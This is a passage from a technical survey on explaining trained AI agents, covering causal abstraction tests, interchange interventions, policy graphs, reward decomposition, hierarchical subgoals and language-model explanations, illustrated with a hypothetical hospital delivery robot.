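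The mapping also works in reverse, so a system can explain low-level behaviour in high-level terms. After the agent in the example drives along two particular roads, the system can report that the agent took route A, that the shipment is now at the junction, and that delivery is not yet possible. To guarantee a single such report, Banihashemi and colleagues require that different high-level actions never share a low-level execution, that no finished execution can continue into a longer one of the same action, and that every action involves at least one low-level step. If "patrol" and "deliver" could both consist of driving to the ward and back, the system couldn't determine which one the robot had done.

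These guarantees concern two theories that people have written. They can't show that the low-level theory describes the real robot correctly, and a trained network doesn't come with such a theory.

### Swapping part of a computation

Researchers can test a high-level account of a neural network by changing the network's activations and seeing whether the output changes as the account predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its version of this test, called an interchange intervention, with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that a particular group of activations holds S. The test needs a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, here (4, 5, 6).

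1. Work out the prediction from the hypothesis. The source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9. Putting this in place of the base's own S gives 9 + 3 = 12, where the base alone would give 6.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold S.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the network finish and check whether its output is 12.
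5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If the output stays at 6, the later layers are probably ignoring those activations. If it becomes 15, the activations carry the whole sum. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis only weakly. Each source number is three more than its base counterpart, so activations that held y + z would also produce 12 (1 + 5 + 6). A source of (2, 4, 7) would distinguish these possibilities, because swapping x + y would give 9, y + z would give 12 and x + z would give 11. For a full match, the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs.

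Probing, an older method, trains a small classifier to predict a quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the quantity, and Geiger and colleagues built a network where this happens. They then applied the interchange test to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. A network based on the language model BERT, with 88 per cent accuracy, partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm behind the test sentences. A simpler network with 46 per cent accuracy showed no such structure.

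Because real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that come out as predicted. In the notation of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, it is

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where the sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a test set D. N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

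Finding the right activations is harder than the addition example suggests, because networks tend to spread a quantity over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Distributed alignment search deals with this by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates and rotating back. It learns the rotation by training on swaps whose predicted results are known. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that, in a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, a rotation revealed the expected algorithm even though no set of individual neurons matched it.

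Pîslar and colleagues ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add numbers from 1 to 10. Through the fourth of its twelve layers, x, y and z were still separate, and by the eleventh the model had added all three. In between, the account in which the model adds x and y first fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because the model reads from left to right, but it fitted only some of the inputs.

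A different hypothesis, that the model computes the whole sum in one step, scored perfectly at every layer because it does not specify what happens between input and output. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis could have failed. A middling score is also hard to interpret, since an account with 70 per cent accuracy may be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues address this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm fitted perfectly on more than half of them, but one combination fitted perfectly on 88 per cent.

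### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the general definition of causal abstraction also allows complex ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under four assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart. Every layer must be able to lead to any output. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

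The proof succeeds because an unrestricted mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer still holds all the information about x, y and z, the mapping can calculate x + y, y + z or any other function of them and treat the result as a stored variable. After the swap, the mapping can set the activations to whatever values make the rest of the network produce the predicted output.

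Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a complex non-linear mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. This is an intuitive reason to prefer linear mappings, but the paper gives no formal one, and in some cases they too scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

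One reply, from the same paper, is that testing on new cases exposes some false matches, provided the new cases are different enough. The mappings carried over to unseen sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the sentences contained names absent from the training data. The mappings had fitted particular names and had not found a general mechanism.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because anyone with that mapping could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they hold that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in untested situations. For example, if a model really checks whether a price lies between two numbers, it should still do so when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found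 with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations.

The reason they give for preferring linear mappings is that later layers can probably use information easily if a linear mapping can extract it. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found small networks that did. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

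Linear mappings are unsafe too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can join two directions in a network's activations that have unrelated roles, one separating the inputs into groups and the other steering the output. Suppose the camera robot's network registers the time of day but never uses it to choose a route. A mapping could tie that unused signal to the direction that controls the route. Swapping "afternoon" into a morning trip would then send the robot down the service corridor, and its engineers would mistake it for the clock robot.

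The paper's most realistic case is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. The hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, taking "no carry" from 18 + 11 and inserting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation followed by a linear mapping of two dimensions could produce such changes reliably, but a rotation alone could not. When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations, its accuracy on ordinary additions fell only to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent.

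So those dimensions could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without them. The deletion test is strong but not conclusive evidence, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers also made Pythia, another language model, appear to follow an invented grammar rule that gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. The hospital robot's engineers would need to vary the crowd and the hour separately, try the mapping on conditions absent from its training, such as night trips, and delete the supposed feature to see whether the robot's choices get worse. Behavioural tests, such as emptying the corridor, would provide separate evidence. If the engineers can still retrain the network, they could also build the structure in during training. *Inducing Causal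 Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes training a network so that swaps have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts.

### Checks on larger models

Researchers have used linear mappings to look for causal variables in language models on many narrow tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), pronoun choice. These searches sometimes fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in two versions of a model doing four-digit addition. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for the other. The models may store the carry in a form the search could not find, or they may add in some other way.

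Llama 3.1 8B is far larger than GPT-2 small, but the experiment on it still tested only one yes-or-no variable in two-digit addition. An agent that books travel or plans deliveries combines many such variables over many steps, and a researcher would need a hypothesis about all of them before testing any swaps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

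## Extracting the reasons behind a trained policy

Swapping activations can test an account of an agent, but someone has to propose the account first. The hospital robot's developers have a trained network but no written rules or plans to base one on. They can draw on logs of what the robot did, their working knowledge of corridors and crowds, and the reward they trained it on. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers built explanation methods from each of these sources, mostly for games and simulated machines simple enough to check by eye. Others trained agents from the start to choose among named subgoals, so the agent's structure contains something like a plan.

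### Grouping situations into a graph

A policy graph is a diagram that summarises logged behaviour. Each node stands for a kind of situation, and each arrow shows an action and the situation it tends to lead to. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, started this line of work with a system for robots that share a workplace with people. The system could describe both hand-written controllers and ones trained by reinforcement learning, and it answered co-workers' questions about them.

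Developers supply such a system with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the agent's state, each paired with a phrase such as "the main corridor is crowded". To answer "when do you do X?", the system collects the recorded states in which X is the agent's most likely action, then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that describes those states.

Suppose the hospital robot's predicates are "main corridor crowded", "rear door open" and "battery low". Its logs cover all eight combinations, and it takes the service corridor in only two of them. In both, the main corridor is crowded and the rear door is open, but the battery is low in one and not in the other. Since the battery makes no difference, the answer is "when the main corridor is crowded and the rear door is open".

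A graph can answer other questions too. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, set out revised algorithms for two of them. For "what will you do in situation X?", the program averages over the recorded states s that fit X, weighting each by how often it occurred:

P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) / Σ P(s).

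Suppose the robot met a crowded corridor 30 times with the rear door open and 10 times with it shut, and took the service corridor only when the door was open. The answer for "crowded" is then 75 per cent. To answer "why didn't you do a?", the program finds the most similar recorded states in which the agent does a and lists the predicates that differ. A nurse who asks why the robot avoided the main corridor would learn that it uses that corridor in the same conditions when there is no crowd. This is the kind of contrastive answer Miller recommended, and the program produces it from logs alone.

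A graph with a node for every combination of predicates quickly becomes unreadable as predicates are added. *CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of nodes by grouping states before describing them. It takes fewer than 500 recorded steps as input. For each step it stores the state, the action, the next state, the value the agent assigns to the state, and the policy's entropy in that state. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, and it is zero when the agent is certain to take one of them.

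CAPS groups the states with a decision tree, a series of tests on features of the state that each send a case down one of two branches. Its method, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded states and trains the tree to tell the real states from the artificial ones. The learned tests mark out regions where real states are dense, and each region becomes one node of the graph. If the robot usually finds either one or two people in the main corridor or more than ten, the tree will probably split somewhere between two and ten.

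Moving up the tree merges neighbouring groups, and moving down splits them, so the height of the tree sets the level of abstraction. A user can choose the height, or CAPS can choose it by minimising

ζ(C) + (1/|C|) Σ H(Π(c)) + α|C|,

where C is the set of groups at a given height and |C| is their number. H(Π(c)) is the entropy of the mix of actions the agent takes within group c, so the second term penalises groups in which it behaves inconsistently. The third term penalises large graphs, with α setting how strongly. The first, ζ(C), measures how well the graph's arrows reproduce the agent's own valuations. It is the average of (V(c) − γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′))², where V(c) is the mean value the agent gives to states in c, P(c, c′) is the share of recorded steps from c that lead to c′, and γ is the discount factor. As published, this formula leaves out the reward earned during the step, so even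 a perfect graph can have a score above zero.

CAPS calculates each arrow's probability from the recorded steps. If 45 of the 50 steps from "outside the pharmacy, corridor crowded" lead to "in the service corridor", that arrow gets a probability of 0.9. CAPS then labels each node with the predicates that hold in more than a set share of its states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated, and with "or" if they are not or if they can't both be true.

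Hayes and Shah's system included a predicate only if it held in every state of the group, so a single exception could remove it. For one group of states in Cartpole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, this rule produced no description. CAPS, which uses a looser rule, described the same group as having the pole upright, the cart moving left or right, and the cart on the left or in the middle. This description is true but rules out very little, which shows that the looser rule can produce labels that are nearly uninformative.

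The graphs are more useful where the agent's strategy is surprising. In Mountain Car, another standard task, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill on its right. The CAPS graph shows that the car rocks back and forth at the bottom until it is high on the left slope, then stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it over. Someone who saw only the picture would expect it to accelerate right.

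*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS to answer "why not?" questions. The extended system marks as critical the tenth of the nodes where the policy's entropy is lowest, meaning that the agent is most committed to one action. At those nodes it forces a different action, lets the agent carry on as usual, and reports how many steps the task then takes and how likely the agent is to fail. If forced into the crowded corridor, the hospital robot might need 90 seconds instead of 65 and fail in one trip out of ten.

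Johnson's Debrief also reran decisions, but it changed the situation to see what the agent would choose, whereas Liu and colleagues change the choice to see what happens next. The nurse learns what the alternative would have led to, but not which feature of the situation influenced the network's choice. The probability of failure is also an estimate, produced by a second neural network trained on about 100,000 samples. A later project, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), adds intentions to the graph so that it can be used to answer "how" and "why" questions as well as "what" questions.

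### How closely a graph imitates its agent

A policy graph is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable stand-in for the agent. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of steps on which the graph's action matches the agent's. McCalmone and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks, averaging over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat two earlier kinds of policy graph in every task but one, a simple grid world where a rival method could in effect memorise which action went with which state.

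As a harder test, Domènech i Vila and colleagues had an agent act from the graph. In Cartpole, the original network kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65 per cent of trials, and the graph agent did so in 78.16 per cent. Their movements matched less closely, with a correlation of only 0.26 for the cart's motion and 0.55 for the pole's. The graph agent also had more early failures, around steps 25 to 50, which the researchers attribute to detail lost when they converted the cart's exact position and speed into predicates.

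Two controllers can succeed equally often by different means, so an equal success rate is weak evidence that a graph contains the agent's reasons. Step-by-step fidelity to the agent's actions is better evidence, but researchers normally measure it in the situations the agent usually meets. A graph of the clock robot built from data on ordinary weekdays could match the robot at every step and still attribute its detours to the crowd instead of the clock.

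The choice of predicates matters even more when several agents work together. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also studied Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Their ten predicates allow 37,324,800 combinations, most of which will never appear in a log. When the graph agent reaches an unrecorded combination, it uses the action from a recorded state that differs in only one predicate, or acts at random if there is no such state. They found that the graph needed predicates about the partner to reproduce cooperative behaviour. Without those predicates, an explanation could not have mentioned the partner, even if the partner strongly affected the agent's choices.

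The answers also became harder to read. In one example, an agent holding a finished soup at the serving counter will "interact" with 94 per cent probability, which is easy to follow. But the reply to "when do you interact?" was a list of 159 coded states. Domènech i Vila and colleagues suggest searching for the few predicates sufficient to cause the action, which would be a partial return to Hayes and Shah's short descriptions.

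Saulières counts 17 methods that imitate a trained agent with a decision tree, nine that use a graph, and a few that use programs, rules or equations. Trees also involve a trade-off between accuracy and readability. If each test involves a single feature, such as "more than six people", a person can follow the path to an action. Many of the methods instead test a weighted sum of features, which shows how much each feature counts but is harder to understand. In one of these methods, the tree needed 1.1 per cent as many parameters as the network it imitated, which would still be 11,000 parameters for a network with a million.

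### Tracing an action to its reward

A description of what an agent does in each situation leaves out the purpose of its actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) identifies that purpose by following an action's effects until they reach something that earns reward. Its "action influence model" is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each labelled with the action that produces the effect. Someone who knows the task draws the arrows. While the agent trains, a program uses its logged experience to fit an equation for each effect that estimates the effect's size.

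Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. Building supply depots increases the number of depots, which supports a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. A complete answer to "why build a supply depot?" would include this whole chain. Because long chains would overwhelm people, they define a "minimally complete" explanation, which keeps only the action's first effect, the rewarded outcomes and the immediate causes of those outcomes.

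In a chain for the hospital robot, taking the service corridor might lead to meeting fewer people, then swerving less often, then having fewer close passes, and so losing fewer points. The shortened answer leaves out the swerving: "The robot took the service corridor to meet fewer people, because it aims to avoid close passes."

For a "why not?" question, the program traces a chain for each action and reports the differences. In the example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, but the best number according to the equations is three. The program uses a template to turn this into a sentence, which says that a depot is the better choice because the agent needs more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

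Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program assumes the agent will act to close the gap between a variable's present value and its predicted value, so it picks the action whose equation shows the largest gap. With the best of three methods for fitting the equations, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, 86.0 per cent in Cartpole and 69.7 per cent in Mountain Car. Cartpole has only two actions, so guessing would score about half. The weakest result, 56.9 per cent, came from a walking robot with continuous movements, which the method can't yet handle properly. Simple linear equations usually did about as well as neural networks.

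The method's main requirement is the hand-drawn diagram. Madumal and colleagues call this a weakness, but they argue that the direction of cause and effect is much easier to specify than a full model of the task and can be checked against logged data. If a developer leaves out the arrow from the service corridor to a longer trip, no explanation will include the time the robot loses.

The chain describes how actions affect the world, but the agent's network may not contain that knowledge. The method would produce the same chain for the camera robot and the clock robot, since the service corridor leads to fewer close passes whichever input made the robot choose it. The chain gives a good reason for the action, but the method never examines the network, so it can't show whether that was the robot's reason.

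### Splitting the score

The robot's scores come from the network, but when the main corridor's score fell from 25 to 20, the engineer could not tell whether a close pass or a longer trip had lowered it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues removed this ambiguity by having the agent keep a separate score for each kind of reward.

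Suppose the score of 25 consists of 100 for the delivery, −55 for time and −20 for close passes. With the learning rate of 0.1, a trip of 75 seconds with one close pass moves the time score to −57 and the close-pass score to −23. A trip of 125 seconds without a close pass moves them to −62 and −18. The total is 20 after either trip, but the engineer can tell from the separate scores which trip occurred.

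Formally, the reward is a sum of parts, one for each type c, and so is the action value: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). After each step, the agent updates every part:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α (r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)).

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total score in the next state. All the parts must use this same action because the agent will take it. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the agent stores its scores in a table and tries every action often enough, each part converges to the correct value for the best overall policy.

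An earlier method, HRA, calculates each part's score as if the agent will do whatever is best for that part alone. For the hospital robot, the time score would be based on taking short routes from now on and the collision score on taking long ones, but no real trip could do both. In a small grid world, an HRA agent standing just below a treasure repeatedly drove into a wall until the episode ended, because one part's score counted the treasure and another's counted collecting some gold first, although no single path could match both scores. An explanation based on such scores describes a future that the agent will not bring about.

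With the scores in parts, the program can compare two actions. Suppose the developers retrain the hospital robot with rewards on a smaller scale, and on a busy afternoon its network produces these estimates:

| | Delivery | Time | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route (service corridor) | 8.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| Short route (main corridor) | 8.0 | −1.2 | −2.6 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.7 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

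The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call the reward difference explanation. Collision risk favours the long route by 2.2, time favours the short route by 0.7, and delivery makes no difference. Unlike the goal account, these numbers show how the robot weighed time against collision risk.

Some agents have more reward types than a person wants to read about. The video game Dota 2, on which researchers have trained agents, has over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages whose total exceeds d, the total of its disadvantages. Here d = 0.7, and the advantage in collision risk alone is 2.2, so the robot's reason is "there was less risk of a collision".

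A second calculation selects which disadvantages to mention. The value v is the sum of the chosen advantages, leaving out the smallest. The explanation mentions the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds v, because they show why every chosen advantage is needed. When the only chosen advantage is the long route's lower risk, v is zero, so the explanation also says that the route was slower but that the lower risk outweighed this.

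The calculation is more useful when there are more reward types. Suppose the long route gained 2.2 on collisions and 0.9 on noise, and lost 2.5 on time and 0.2 on battery use. The disadvantages total 2.7, so the gain on collisions is no longer enough and the explanation must also include noise. Leaving out noise gives v = 2.2, and the loss on time alone exceeds this. The nurse would therefore hear about collisions, noise and time, but not battery use.

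Developers may benefit more from these comparisons than nurses do. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also receives "shaping" rewards, which make learning easier by rewarding things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents that landed safely, and were surprised to find that almost every decision depended on these extra rewards. The crash penalty hardly mattered, even near the ground. Decomposing the scores revealed both this problem and a fault in training, which would have been hidden in the total. The fault showed up in some agents as large positive scores for reward types that can only be negative.

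The method needs a reward that divides into meaningful parts. Most designers already have one because they tend to build rewards by adding up terms. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes how an agent can learn to divide a single-number reward into parts so that pursuing one doesn't also collect another. A person would still have to inspect and name each learned part.

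It also needs access to training. An ordinary finished agent has only total scores, so its developers have to either retrain it with separate scores or keep its policy fixed and learn separate scores for its existing behavior. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended the idea to actor-critic algorithms, a large family in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value.

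More recent methods divide the score by time. The collision-risk score of −2.6 doesn't show whether the robot expects trouble outside the pharmacy or at the far end of the corridor. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* splits the estimate by when the agent expects each reward, and reports that agents trained on Atari games can be retrained to produce such estimates with little loss of performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the outcomes the agent can expect at successive moments after it. For someone meeting the robot at the ward, such a forecast is probably more useful than a total.

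### Subgoals with names

None of these methods gives the nurse a plan, such as "go to the rear door, then hand over the medicines". One option is to reconstruct a plan from the logs. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) does this for a team of four tanks in StarCraft. The program stores the team's moves in a memory model that merges similar events, with an adjustable setting for how coarse the result is. It reduced a winning game of 254 time steps to a table of 26 entries, such as moving east during steps 9 to 16 or attacking a particular enemy. The table makes the game much easier to follow, but it doesn't give the purpose of any move.

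A hierarchical agent has the plan built in, usually as two layers of policies. The upper layer chooses a subgoal, and the lower layer picks the individual movements that pursue it. Engineers developed this arrangement to help agents learn long tasks, and the extra level of explanation was a by-product. Saulières lists 20 such methods, of which 12 aim to make the agent understandable. Some attach words or symbols to the subgoals. In three others, a planning program writes the upper-level plan from named actions, and the agent learns a separate policy for carrying out each one.

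A hierarchical hospital robot could display its current subgoal, "go to the rear door", without any surrogate, but the label's accuracy depends on how the robot was trained. If the developers reward the lower policy only for reaching the rear door, the label describes what the policy learned to do. If they train both layers together on the overall reward and name the subgoals afterwards, a subgoal is just a signal from one network to another. The lower policy might respond to "rear door" by going there on most days and waiting outside the pharmacy on others, because both earned reward.

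The right standard here is soundness, as Banihashemi and colleagues define it. The subgoal's name is reliable if the lower policy ends at the rear door whenever the upper level implies that it will. Engineers can test this by setting the subgoal from many starting positions and at different hours, and counting how often the robot arrives. A planner makes the test easier to specify because it lists the conditions and effects of each named action in advance. Some methods also define each subgoal by a logical formula, so software can check whether the agent has reached it.

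A correct name still doesn't explain why the upper policy chose the rear door over the front entrance. Saulières describes a 2023 method by Rietz and colleagues that combines a hierarchical policy with decomposed rewards. With this method, the hospital robot could report its subgoal and give lower collision risk as the reason.

### Choosing a method

These methods suit different questions, and they ask for different things from the people who build the agent.

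| Method | What it can describe | What people must supply | How closely it follows the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy graph | What the agent does in each kind of situation | Logs and predicates | Can match its success rate while moving differently |
| Action influence model | What an action is meant to achieve | A diagram of causes and effects | Predicted 57 to 95 per cent of next actions |
| Reward decomposition | How the agent weighed its aims in one choice | A divisible reward and access to training | Uses the agent's own scores, if it has learned them correctly |
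| Hierarchical policy | The subgoal the agent is pursuing | Named subgoals, before training | Depends on how reliably the lower policy reaches each subgoal |

A safety officer who has only a finished robot and its logs can use a policy graph straight away, or an action influence model if someone can draw the diagram. If the hospital is still commissioning the robot, the developers can divide the reward with little extra work. This gives the most direct evidence, because the robot ranks routes using the same numbers that appear in the explanation. Naming subgoals requires the most planning, because the developers have to decide in advance what the robot's plans can consist of. A language model could use any of these structures to write the answer in prose.

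All four depend on words that people chose, and each could wrongly attribute the clock robot's detours to the crowd or to collision risk. A policy graph would show the error only if someone had included the hour among the predicates and some trips from quiet public holidays in the logs. For such a trip, the action influence model would trace the same arrows to the same purpose, although its equations might show that neither route had anyone to avoid. The decomposed scores would still put the main corridor's collision risk at −2.6 at three o'clock, even though the corridor was empty. The engineers could see from that figure which part of the score is wrong, though not that the clock is the cause, and they could then change the robot's inputs one at a time until the figure changes.

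## Putting the account into words, pictures and dialogue

On the busy afternoon, the hospital robot scored the service corridor 2.2 better for collision risk and the main corridor 0.7 better for time. An engineer can read those numbers. The nurse needs a sentence, a picture or an answer to her question, and converting the numbers into any of these always loses some detail. It can also add content that isn't in the scores, because a language model can write a convincing reason for the trip without having seen them.

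### Templates and learned rationalisations

The oldest method is the template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills in. For the hospital robot, the template could be "The robot took route X because there was less Y", where the program inserts the route and its largest advantage. Hayes and Shah's robots and Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft agent both answered this way. A template can't supply a reason that the extraction step didn't find, so an engineer who doubts the sentence can trace it back to a score or a predicate. But developers have to write a template for every kind of question, and the explanation includes whatever the extraction step produced, even if a person would have left it out.

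Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, replaced templates with language learned from people. Twelve volunteers talked aloud about what they were doing as they played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Afterwards they matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences in particular situations, so that they had a correct answer for every possible move.

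They then trained a neural network, of a kind used for machine translation, to turn moves into sentences. Its input was the triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state of the game before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the state after it. To score a sentence, they worked out which grammar rule had most likely produced it and checked whether that was the right rule for the situation. The network was right 69 to 80 per cent of the time on three maps with different numbers of obstacles. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17 to 20 per cent.

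This accuracy measures how closely the sentence matches what a player would have said. Nothing in the triple comes from inside the agent, so two agents that make the same move in the same situation get the same kind of sentence, whatever caused the move.

Ehsan and colleagues set out to produce rationalisations, not accurate accounts of the decision. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, but still learn something about each other from these explanations. Rationalisations are also quick enough for someone working beside a machine, and the researchers suggest adding other methods when a person needs a more accurate answer.

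The argument is somewhat convincing for a remark such as "I'm waiting for the trolley to pass", from which the nurse learns what the robot is doing. It is much less convincing for the safety officer, who would hear the same reassuring reason from a robot that ignores crowds. Jacovi and Goldberg gave this kind of text generator as an example of plausibility without faithfulness.

### A language model writing from a decision path

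A modern language model doesn't need think-aloud data to produce such reasons, because it has already read a great many human explanations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, tried to keep a model's account close to the agent by restricting what it writes from. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a decision tree that imitates the agent.
2. For the action in question, follow the tree from the top down to that action and list the tests along the way. This list is the decision path.
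3. Turn the path into text, and give it to the language model with a description of the task, instructions for reading the path and a few examples.
4. Let the model write the explanation and answer follow-up questions.

They tested it on two simulated rescuers in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims. Some agents explored every room before going back to help. Others dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and a third kind moved in a fixed pattern and ignored both.

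Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. An observer can't tell from the move which one the engineer is heading for. But if the decision path tests only whether rooms have been explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble for now. In ambiguous cases like this, the model identified the exploring strategy 90 per cent of the time when given the path. It never did so when given sample states and actions instead, or only the current observation, because it assumed that the agent would go straight for the rubble, as a sensible person might. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

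The researchers also counted explanations that contained hallucinations, which are fluent but false details. The rate was between 0 and 15 per cent when the model was given the decision path, depending on the agent's strategy and situation, and between 12 and 60 per cent when it had no information about the agent's past behaviour. Giving the model sample states and actions sometimes led to a higher rate than giving it no information, apparently because it answered more cautiously without any. People comparing the explanations didn't rate the ones with invented details lower, so a developer can't rely on readers to catch them.

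An explanation can contain few inventions and still be unfaithful. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the work, that the tree only approximates the agent. If a tree fitted to the clock robot tests for a crowd, the language model will write about the crowd even if the robot ignores it, and checking the text against the tree will reveal no error.

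The path also covers only the current choice. When the rescuers who acted at once were about to finish an immediate goal, the model predicted their next action correctly in 40 per cent of cases, because the path rarely contained anything about what came next.

The language model's main advantage over a template is that the user can ask follow-up questions. The shorter paper reproduces an exchange about a medic that moves towards an unexplored room. A user asks why the medic didn't consider the victim in another room. The model answers that the victim is missing from the decision path, so either the medic's observation didn't include the victim or the medic ignored this information, which would be a flaw in how it decides. A template would have needed a sentence written in advance for that question. Participants preferred the model's explanations to template versions of the same paths. The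 template versions often mentioned unhelpful facts, such as someone not being in a room.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses a language model to interpret the user's question, but takes the answer from a list of conditions associated with each action. The framework also evaluates how well those conditions represent the agent's recorded data. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) train the model that writes the explanations, using rewards from a second model that learns how people judge explanations. Evaluators could predict the agent's decisions more accurately from the resulting text than from the output of models trained by standard methods. This test is more informative than a preference score because people may prefer a false explanation.

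### One trip at three levels

A decision path explains one action, but the safety officer wants to know how the robot behaves in general. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025) use a language model to summarise an agent's general behaviour from recordings of it. Their system, SySLLM, begins with a captioner, a program that describes each observation and action in words. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, a caption lists which way the player is facing, what it is carrying, what is nearby and what it does next.

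For agents in small grid worlds, captions from 50 episodes (complete attempts at a task) fitted into one prompt. Crafter's episodes were too long for that, so the language model summarised each of five episodes and then combined the summaries. The conference version of *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general procedure that splits the record until every part fits, summarises each part, then summarises the summaries, repeating if they are still too long.

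For the hospital robot's busy afternoon, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | Text | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Step | "Eight people in the main corridor. Rear door open. Battery at 60 per cent. Action: turn right." | The robot's scores, and anything the captioner has no words for |
| Episode | "The robot found the main corridor crowded, took the service corridor and delivered the medicines in 65 seconds." | The battery level, the number of people and the individual turns |
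| Policy | "The robot usually takes the service corridor when the main corridor is crowded, and the shorter route otherwise." | This trip, the delivery time and any exceptions |

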